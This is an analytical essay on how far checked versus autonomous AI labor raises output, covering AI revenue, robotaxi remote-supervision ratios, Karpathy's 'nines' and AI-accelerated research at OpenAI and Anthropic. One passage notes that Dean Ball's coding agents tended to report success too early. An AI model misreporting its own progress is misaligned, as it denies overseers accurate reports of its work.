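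The comparison still favors Aschenbrenner in one respect, because firms spend far more on labor than on power. If power is 3 percent of a factory's costs, free power saves only 3 percent. If office workers are half of a firm's costs and an agent costs a tenth as much as a person, replacing them all saves 45 percent, even if the firm redesigns nothing. If people still had to review all the agents' work, at GPT-5's checking ratio of 0.27 on GDPval, the firm would keep most of that saving, about 31 percent of its costs, provided the agents never failed. But it would have to turn some of its staff into full-time reviewers and find other work for the rest, which is the kind of reorganization Aschenbrenner expected to be slow.

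### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Patel goes further than Aschenbrenner in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling slow diffusion "cope", an excuse that hides how much the models still can't do. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks firms would find it easier to hire than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever other copies had learned. Hiring people is also risky because it is hard to tell in advance who will be good, whereas a firm with one good AI worker could run another copy of it.

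Patel illustrates the missing ability with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her recent work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem they could easily train a model to solve. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job involves many small judgments like this one that change from day to day. Nobody would pay to train a model for each of them, whereas a person learns them on the job.

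If Patel is right, a good deal of what firms call integration is a substitute for on-the-job learning. They write long instructions, clean up their files and build special tools because the AI can't learn how the firm works on its own. This work would take less time with a better learner, so it isn't evidence that any technology, however capable, would spread slowly. A reader who commented on the essay suggested that a large group of agents might notice that they lacked a skill and build their own training for it. The group could then learn new jobs faster than people even if each agent learned slowly.

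Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who compares AGI to highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants. Byrnes asks how these immigrants manage to integrate into an economy immediately, and writes that whatever the answer, AGI will be able to do it too.

### What better AI doesn't speed up

Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, think this gets the cause of the delay wrong. They expect organizations, liability rules and laws to adapt slowly, whatever AI can do. In the AI Snake Oil essay, they also warn that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare a system AGI in the near future, so an announcement would be a poor guide to economic change. Narayanan makes a similar point about benchmarks in his slides, writing that we can't tell from evaluating a model whether products built on it are useful.

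Even if an insurance company had a flawless agent to decide claims, it would still have to settle who is responsible for any claim the agent wrongly refuses. It might also need a regulator's approval and new terms from its own insurers, and it would have to decide what its claims staff will do instead. A better model makes some of these negotiations easier because there is less to worry about, but the people involved still have to reach agreement.

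Patel and Byrnes could answer that the same company hires new claims handlers all the time and has them working within weeks. It can do this because the institutions around the job were built for people. An immigrant joins a firm that already has managers, contracts and a payroll, under laws that determine who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. A dishonest employee can be fired, sued or sent to prison. Firms and governments would have to create some equivalent for AI workers, though only once for each type of work and not for every new agent.

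Byrnes's comparison is stronger because it includes entrepreneurial immigrants, who can start their own companies instead of waiting for old ones to change. A startup whose human owner accepts legal responsibility could have AI do nearly everything else. Such startups might grow quickly in software or marketing, but in banking or medicine they would need the same licenses as everybody else. Licensing often delays human immigrants too. A foreign surgeon, however skilled, may have to requalify for years before operating.

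Scale is another difference. David and Wright note that before 1914 an average of more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States, about 1 percent of the population. AI workers might double the office workforce in a few years, and firms would need new projects, equipment and managers to make use of them. The history of the 1920s also suggests that cheap labor can slow reorganization. Wages rose when immigration ended, which helped push factories toward better methods. With a large supply of cheap AI workers, firms might feel less pressure to redesign anything.

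So the immigrant comparison supports a faster start for autonomous AI labor than for earlier technologies, at least in lightly regulated work. It gives much weaker support for a faster start for checked AI, because nobody can leave checked AI to do a job unsupervised as they would a skilled immigrant.

Slow adoption and missing capability may also be harder to separate than either side assumes. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change, raises the possibility in its subtitle that AGI can't be developed in an ivory tower. If agents can become fully capable only by doing real jobs, slow adoption would delay the capability as well as its use. Patel himself expects future agents to learn mainly at work and to pool what they learn. He thinks this learning would bring diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn much more from their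 clients than the next thousand.

### Patel's revenue test, a year later

Patel's main evidence that models were not yet capable enough was how little money they made. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. This exaggerated the gap even then, and three orders of magnitude would have been closer. A ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is $3 billion, but OpenAI alone reached an annualized $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*.

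By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together reportedly had annualized revenue of about $135 billion. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) relied on a single source. If knowledge workers' wages come to $30 trillion, that is one dollar of revenue for every $220 of wages, a gap of a little over two orders of magnitude.

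No outside auditor has checked these figures, and a run rate projects revenue from a recent period over a whole year. OpenAI's figure is also so far above the roughly $40 billion that The Business Times reported seven weeks earlier, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, that the two may not measure quite the same thing. Even with the lower figure, the total is about $105 billion, and the gap is still between two and three orders of magnitude.

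Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on learning from experience. But they already earn much of that amount, more than three years early, with agents that are still poor at learning on the job. As far as anyone can tell, people still check most of the work that customers pay for, so this revenue is fairly good evidence that checked AI is worth a lot to the firms that buy it.

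The revenue is not proof that those firms produce much more. Some of it comes from private subscribers, and some from companies that are only experimenting. The 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied presumably paid for their agents too, yet their output of finished software barely changed.

Revenue is also a doubtful measure of capability. Excluding the cost of review, GPT-5 did GDPval tasks for less than a four-hundredth of what experts cost. If AI did all knowledge work for 1 percent of today's wages, AI companies would earn only 1 percent of those wages, within a factor of about two of what they seem to earn now. A chip shortage could keep prices higher, but Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, which would push prices down toward costs. An economy with fully automated offices might therefore never produce the trillions in AI revenue that his test requires.

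### Adoption, profits and productivity

The revenue figures help explain why AI is hard to see in national statistics. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so $135 billion is about 0.1 percent of it. Even if customers gained five times what they paid, world output would rise by less than 1 percent.

Both the Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues and the San Francisco Fed estimate cited by Frey are consistent with an effect of that size. Neither is close to what the accounts should show if checked AI had already transformed the economy.

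Firms are adopting AI fairly quickly. In a Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. That is about six percentage points a year, compared with a little over two for electric motors' share of factory power between 1899 and 1919. The two rates aren't closely comparable, because motors' share of power measures how much work they did, while a firm may count as an AI user because a few employees ask a chatbot for help.

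The spread of AI agents among large companies has not shown up in profits so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. That share would not change if the same companies were now gaining three times as much, and competition may force companies to pass savings on to customers. Still, with so many more companies scaling up agents, one would expect at least a few more to notice an effect on profit.

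### Telling the explanations apart

These figures can't show whether people check AI's work too slowly, AI still can't do enough of the work, or firms need more time to adjust. Evidence from firms that use AI heavily could:

| What limits the gains | What heavy users should experience | A comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification cost | Finished drafts wait for reviewers | In one firm with one model, gains are larger on tasks that are cheap to check |
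| Missing capability | Staff discard or redo much of the AI's work, even after years of practice | Gains rise within weeks of a better model, before the firm reorganizes |
| Adjustment delay | Costs come first, and gains grow with experience | With the same model on the same date, early adopters and new firms gain more than late adopters |

Forecasts depend on what is holding back the gains. If capability is what's missing, autonomous AI labor is a sensible milestone to wait for. If checking is the limit, gains could grow a lot before autonomous labor arrives, provided the checking ratio falls. If firms mainly need time to reorganize, large gains might come twenty years after they start, as in American factories. A better model would bring that date forward only if it made reorganizing easier.

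Existing studies rarely make these comparisons cleanly, because models improve at the same time as firms gain experience. The longer waits for code review in Chen and Stratton's data are the best sign that verification slows work down. But reviewers also sent back more of the requests, so the waits may be partly due to code that wasn't good enough.

At He and colleagues' company, AI raised output much more in newer repositories than in older ones. This gap closely resembles the advantage new factories had over old ones in the 1920s, which would suggest an adjustment delay. But the gap could also mean that AI works poorly on old, complicated code, and that a better model would do well in both.

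A large firm could test what limits its gains from AI by giving a new model to half its teams a month before the others. If those teams' finished output rose straight away, the previous model's capability had been the limit. If they produced more drafts but no more finished work, the firm could lend some of them extra reviewers for another month. Teams that then finished more had been short of checking time, while the rest of that group would need to look at how they organize their other work.

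National surveys can't measure any of this while they mainly record whether a firm uses AI. They would be much more useful if they also recorded how long the firm has used agents and how many hours a week its staff spend checking the agents' output.

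## Driver assistance and driverless taxis

AI already steers and brakes many cars while the driver watches the road, and it drives several thousand taxis that carry passengers in American cities with nobody at the wheel. A car that a person must watch saves almost no labor. The labor a driverless car saves depends on how many such cars one person can look after.

### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both, while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, such as slow highway traffic, but the driver must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions,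 and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

Level 2 can make a long trip less tiring and may prevent some crashes. But a person must always be ready to take over, as ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains, so an hour's drive still takes an hour of somebody's time. An economist may be able to check an AI memo in an eighth of the time it takes to write one, but a driver has to supervise the whole trip because checking it afterwards is too late. A delivery company that put Level 2 systems in all its vans would have the same wage bill as before.

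The saving starts at Level 4, but reaching a higher level doesn't guarantee it. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it moved the human supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat. This was enough to put the service at a higher level of automation for crash reporting, according to ArenaEV, but Tesla was still paying one person per car.

### From a desert race to half a million rides a week

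In 2005, five vehicles drove themselves around a 132-mile desert course in a race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The California Public Utilities Commission set up its programs for self-driving taxis in 2018 and issued the first permits for driverless passenger service in 2021, but the service did not become widespread until late 2022.

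Regulators fully approved driverless taxis from Waymo and its rival Cruise in San Francisco in August 2023. Cruise stopped operating a few months later because of safety and regulatory problems, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026. It took 19 years after the desert race to reach 50,000 rides a week, and about two more years to reach ten times that number.

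Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). It doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg estimates cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026) add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 around San Francisco. In California, Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

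Tesla sells ordinary drivers a system called Full Self-Driving, which they must supervise constantly. Tesla says customers' cars may run without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only in zones where its robotaxis already operate, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Its separate robotaxi service covers parts of six metropolitan areas, and in the San Francisco Bay Area every car still has a safety driver.

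Tesla took more than a year to remove the supervisors from its robotaxis in Austin. Some cars ran without them earlier, but *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) did not report until August that the whole fleet seemed to be doing so. Tesla counted about 380,000 unsupervised miles by July, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, and nearly 2 million by the end of September. In February, Waymo's cars were already driving twice that September total every week.

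Tesla is expanding quickly, however. In November, the Texas register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 from Tesla and 1,321 from Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car may not be carrying riders yet. About half of Tesla's are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Cybercabs now take passengers in Austin and Dallas.

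This is still tiny next to the economy. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and 4 million miles a week is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of that. Waymo also needs permission to grow. In August 2026 a California regulator ruled on its request to serve more of the state and use a new vehicle, the Ojai (Huneycutt, 2026). The finance chief of Lyft, which services Waymo's cars in Nashville, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale, citing hardware, regulation, operational problems and a backlash against AI (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*). This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a working autonomous system can take many years to spread.

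### What the remote staff do

Driverless vehicles still get help from people. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The truck company Aurora replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its remote specialists can advise a truck but can't drive it. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck pulls safely off the road.

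Waymo gave Markey a similar account in its own letter. Its remote agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, an agent may suggest a path around the obstacle. Other requests are as simple as checking whether a car is empty or clean. Agents take seconds to respond on average, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. The car resolves the vast majority of its requests before the agent replies, and it can reject the agent's suggestion. A more experienced team in the United States handles crashes, police and towing.

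Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. But many of those cars would have been parked or charging. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, so if the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were on the road at once, or 23 per agent. Waymo treats the true ratio as confidential.

All seven companies also refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's data give a good idea of the rate for Waymo. Hubbard reports that remote staff helped at 161,824 stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. If the whole fleet had needed help at this rate in February, each agent would have handled fewer than two such stops an hour and spent most of their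 time on other requests or waiting.

Waymo needs to keep some agents free because many cars may request help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area over 11 hours. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. Many stood still in busy streets, and SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* attributes this to their dependence on a good internet connection. A shortage of agents could have the same effect. If half the cars had requested help in the same minute, 70 agents would have faced about six requests each.

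Remote staff also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information, even though the car was able to reject bad advice. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Samaa TV's *Tesla robotaxis involved in two remotely operated crashes in Texas* (2026) describes a remote operator who steered a stuck car over a curb and into a metal fence.

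These incidents give some support to Koopman's point in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" of driving while a person does part of it. But human taxi drivers can also phone a dispatcher when a road is closed. A car that needs a few seconds of advice every 200 miles gets about as much supervision as a competent driver, so Waymo's cars are a fair example of autonomous AI labor, at least for the driving.

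### What an hour on the road costs in labor

Suppose a supervisor costs the company $20 an hour, an assumed wage that keeps the sums simple. The labor cost of supervising one car for an hour is then $20 divided by the number of cars per person:

| Supervision | Labor cost per vehicle-hour | Saving compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One person per car | $20.00 | – |
| One person per ten cars | $2.00 | $18.00 |
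| One person per forty cars | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Nobody | $0.00 | $0.50 |

Nine tenths of the saving comes from raising the number of cars each person oversees from one to ten. Once each person oversees forty, removing that person would save the company only another 50 cents per car per hour. A forecaster who waited for cars that never needed help would therefore miss almost the entire saving. Going by the official automation level would have meant counting Tesla's first Austin taxis, even though they saved nothing.

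Other human work soon costs more than remote help. In Nashville, Lyft maintains, recharges and cleans cars for a fee per available car. If each car needs an hour of this work for every 12 hours on the road, at the same $20, the work adds $1.67 per vehicle-hour. At forty cars per person, Waymo would gain more from faster cleaning than from cars that never needed remote help.

Empty driving also raises remote labor costs. In California, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard. Hubbard notes that cars need remote help in proportion to the miles they drive, with or without a rider, so the remote labor per passenger mile is nearly double the remote labor per mile driven.

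Moving from ten cars per supervisor to forty is worth little to a company that can hire as many supervisors as it likes. It is worth much more when supervisors are scarce, because a thousand of them can look after 40,000 cars instead of 10,000. This is why the checking ratio matters in the growth models. One supervisor per forty cars is a ratio of 0.025, close to the 0.02 for the Bun port. GPT-5's ratio of 0.27 on GDPval corresponds to one supervisor for fewer than four cars.

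### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy led AI at Tesla for about five years, until 2022. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he used self-driving to explain why he thinks useful AI agents will take longer than many people expect. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one "nine" of reliability, 99 percent is two nines, and 99.9 percent is three. He thinks each nine takes about as much work as the one before, and said that Tesla got through perhaps two or three while he was there.

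Karpathy infers that this will be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He compares today's agents to interns who mostly can't do the work yet, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Mowshowitz answers that a decade "seems like an eternity", but finds the estimate less strange if Karpathy means something close to AGI. Karpathy defines AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. On that reading, the ten years are a forecast for autonomous AI labor, not for when checked agents will become valuable.

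The number of nines also depends on which failures one counts. Waymo's cars stopped for remote help about once every 200 miles in California, so roughly 99.5 percent of miles passed without a stop for help, or a little over two nines. They had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles, including the most minor contacts. That is one every 166,000 miles, or more than five nines. The cars stopped for help about 800 times as often as they were in a collision.

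Waymo could therefore start selling rides long before its cars could handle every situation alone. The cars had to be extremely reliable at avoiding crashes, but they could get confused far more often, because a confused car can usually stop and ask for help. An AI agent that recognizes when it can't handle a task would benefit in the same way, but many agents don't recognize this. Dean Ball's coding agents, for example, tended to report success too early, and a person has to look for such failures.

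Even so, early nines are worth much more in office work than in driving. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and a one-hour review catches every failure, after which the person does the task from scratch. The table compares this with ten hours of driving under supervision:

| AI's success rate | Human time on the office task | Human time on the drive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 hours | 10 hours |
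| 99% | 1.1 hours | 10 hours |
| 99.9% | 1.01 hours | 10 hours |

The office saves eight hours with the first nine of reliability (90%) and less than one more hour with the next two nines, while the driver saves no time until the car is reliable enough to go without a driver. Karpathy may be right about how much work each nine takes, but his analogy is misleading about when office work starts to benefit.

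Further gains in reliability can still help the office by making review less necessary. If a firm trusts an AI with a 99.9 percent success rate enough to review only one task in ten, human time falls from about an hour per task to an average of about six minutes. If the firm still checks every task, the improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth very little.

### Which work resembles driving

Driving is difficult to check because a supervisor has to react in real time, a mistake can kill someone, and nobody can redo a bad trip. Controlling a power grid and monitoring an anesthetized patient are similar. So is some much less dangerous work, such as phone calls with angry customers, because a firm can't take back what its agent has already said.

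A person can review most AI drafts, such as memos, translations or financial models, in a batch the next morning and send back the bad ones. Waymo's human agents have to be free when a car needs help, but an office reviewer can work through a queue without waiting for the next request. The AI can also wait for the reviewer, because an unfinished spreadsheet delays nobody until its deadline, whereas a stopped car may block a street.

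Office work becomes more like driving when an agent can act directly. An accounts agent that pays invoices on its own can send money to a fraudster before anyone checks. Its employer can avoid this by having the agent prepare 200 payments overnight and a person approve them in the morning. A car can't wait for someone to approve each turn. Karpathy thinks some software resembles driving because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. That is a good reason to review such software carefully before release, but unlike in driving, there is usually time to do so.

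In other respects driving is the easier case, because a crash is obvious within seconds and cars repeat similar trips so often that a company can measure small risks. Waymo says that over 127 million miles its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but outsiders can check its crash reports. A law firm writes too few similar memos to measure small risks this way, and an investment may take ten years to succeed or fail.

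The number of AI systems one person can oversee depends on how much time each of them takes up:

systems per person = 60 / human minutes needed per system per hour

Suppose an office agent asks two questions an hour and each takes a person three minutes to answer. Each agent then needs six minutes of attention an hour, so one person can handle ten. If the person also spends 15 minutes reviewing each agent's hourly output, each agent needs 21 minutes, and one person can handle fewer than three. Even if the agents never asked questions, the review alone would limit one person to four. Reviewing only a tenth of the work would take a minute and a half per agent, so one person could oversee eight agents that still ask two questions an hour.

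Waymo has already made this change, since its human agents answer requests from the cars and nobody watches every trip. It told Markey that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to, although the rate of remote assistance stops in California was flat between the second and third quarters of 2026. An office that wants to follow Waymo needs AI agents that request help when they should, and enough records of past work to measure how often they fail to.

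## AI research inside the laboratories

Unlike a better driverless taxi, a better AI model can help its maker build the next one. Only thousands of people do this research, so even doubling their output would hardly show in national statistics. But they produce AI, so if checked AI speeds up their work, autonomous AI labor arrives sooner. The first milestone could therefore help cause the second.

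Davidson's takeoff model includes this effect, which he estimates brought his date for AGI forward by about six years. By contrast, METR (2026) objected in May that the argument about AI research in Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility of a large speedup before AI had fully automated the work.

### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In October 2025, Sam Altman set two targets for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. By September 2026 it was to have AI that could help with research about as well as an intern, and by March 2028 a stronger system that he called an AI researcher. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first target. It defines an intern as a system that can handle clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.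 The AI researcher planned for 2028 is meant to advance deep learning and alignment, also "under human supervision".

Neither of OpenAI's targets requires AI to work without people. The main difference seems to be how much of the problem people define in advance. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours of supervision either system may need, or how often the intern has to succeed.

OpenAI's researchers use their agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and one in ten used more than $7,000 a day. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The agents' running time can include work that nobody uses.

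OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful attempts at tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't report how long this took. A ten-minute correction would be about 3 percent of a six-hour task, while an hour of corrections would be 17 percent. The researcher also has to check the result and deal with failed attempts. The intervention rate is good evidence that agents can't yet do a day's research alone, but it doesn't show that helping them takes much time.

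Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's account is more favorable, but its success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and researchers may have given the AI different tasks in July than in January. The company also reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but notes that its computing power had grown too. It expects overall research to speed up less than these figures suggest.

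One of the clearer gains is in routine troubleshooting. Agents are good at fixing problems with OpenAI's internal research systems, and fewer researchers now ask other teams for help. One team has stopped holding its help sessions. This saves time for both the people who used to wait for answers and those who gave them.

Open-ended research is harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both case studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and newer models have come out since, but the results fit what the companies report about themselves. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of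 what OpenAI's agents write, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says there are still large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 AI "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

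The share jumped from 3 percent in April to 12 percent in May, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. Such a jump doesn't require an equally large change in ability. If Claude was just short of leading many kinds of task in April, a modest improvement could have put it in the lead on all of them.

Claude also assigned the levels, using Slack messages and other internal records to rate the 378 kinds of task into which Anthropic divided its work. Its ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so Claude did fairly well, but the scale is rather loose. A difference of one level matters because the headline figure counts only tasks at AL4. If Claude and the staff both tend to overrate Claude's contribution, comparing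 their ratings won't reveal it.

AL4 can also involve very different amounts of supervision. A task counts as AL4 whether a person approves Claude's result after a glance or after redoing half the analysis. If a glance is enough, Claude gets no more supervision on that task than a trusted employee would, which is close to autonomous AI labor. AL5 requires more independence than most employees have, because the AI would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use without anyone's approval. Anthropic could therefore have some autonomous AI labor without having any work at AL5. To find out, one would need to know how many hours people spend approving Claude's work.

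The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

### How much faster the research goes

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. From August to October, METR examined the question inside the company, using internal data, unreleased models' scores and staff interviews. In its November report, as summarized by Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes about 80 percent of the speedup to AI.

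The two findings are compatible. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8), which is less than two.

Part of METR's evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. Adding other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. The ratio also depends heavily on when the faster trend is assumed to start. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article on GreaterWrong, cites figures that Anthropic published in the spring. Progress is 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends heavily on a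 single new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower.

The work that Claude leads can't explain a speedup of 1.7 by itself. If people spent no time on that 26 percent and as long as ever on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.7, they would also have to do the rest in about a fifth less time, which is plausible because Claude collaborates on most of it. This rough calculation ignores limits other than human time, such as computing power, but it agrees with METR's finding that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers. METR says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers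 describe "signs of life". So checked AI is probably already bringing autonomous AI closer, at least at Anthropic.

### Whether the speedup feeds itself

If research stays at twice its old pace, checked AI makes autonomous AI arrive earlier but doesn't cause an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner.

Suppose that each time AI advances by what used to be a year's worth of progress, it becomes helpful enough to multiply research effort by another 1.5. If research starts at double the old pace, the next three years' worth of progress would take six months, four months and just under three months. But ideas also get harder to find. If each year's worth of progress took 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the two effects would cancel out, and each year's worth would still take six months. If it took twice as much effort, research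 would slow down even though AI kept getting more helpful.

There is no good evidence yet that the feedback loop in AI research sustains itself. According to Globaia, the METR report by Tom Cunningham and colleagues can't distinguish a one-time jump from a self-sustaining loop. METR sees no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the work.

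A few days later, AI Futures Project put METR's estimate into its own model. All six of its forecasters now expect that at some point in 2027, before OpenAI's target date, AI will do all of an AI company's coding and match the best human researchers at choosing what to investigate. At today's pace, 2027 would bring two years' worth of progress, or four or five with the feedback in the group's model. In August even the most bullish forecaster had given less than a 4 percent chance of a pace this fast. Writers at the publication Scheme expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027 if a single larger training run caused the jump and research is really going only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as before. Forecasts are therefore shifting by years because of one evaluator's judgment of one company.

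The feedback could become much stronger once AI can do the research without people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that companies could soon afterwards run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Software can also improve without new factories. With checked AI, extra automated researchers help only as long as people can keep up with checking their work.

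We can't tell from progress in coding when that will happen. Rob Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that as AI takes over coding, staff at AI companies spend less of their time on it. He thinks some of their messier, longer tasks could lag behind by many years.

### What would happen without the people

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, defines three milestones for any sector by imagining that all the people stop working. AI reaches adequacy when it can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

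Her example is farming. If farmers lost all their machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. If the people vanished, output would fall by 100 percent, because the tractors and harvesters would sit idle. The two losses can total more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other. So machines have multiplied farm output more than tenfold without reaching even adequacy.

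An AI company could follow a similar path. Suppose its researchers would make 10 units of progress a year without AI. With invented figures for everything else, the milestones might look like this:

| Stage | AI alone | People and AI together | Loss without AI | Loss without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 17 | 41% | 100% |
| Adequacy | 1 | 30 | 67% | 97% |
| Parity | 11 | 60 | 83% | 82% |
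| Supremacy | 300 | 290 | 97% | None (output rises 3%) |

In the first row, AI has raised output by 70 percent, yet the company would make no progress without its people. By parity, the point when AI alone would achieve more than people alone, output is six times what people managed without AI. The gains in a real company could be much larger or smaller. But a forecaster who watched only the last column would see almost no change between the first two rows, even though output nearly doubled.

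Cotra thinks AI research is probably still in the first row. She expects that if agents replaced all the people, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she isn't certain. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes a rule of thumb from METR that helps explain why. Among tasks that a model completes half the time on average, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Running more agents helps with the tasks they sometimes complete. But if a project includes one essential task they never complete, the project stops there until a person steps in.

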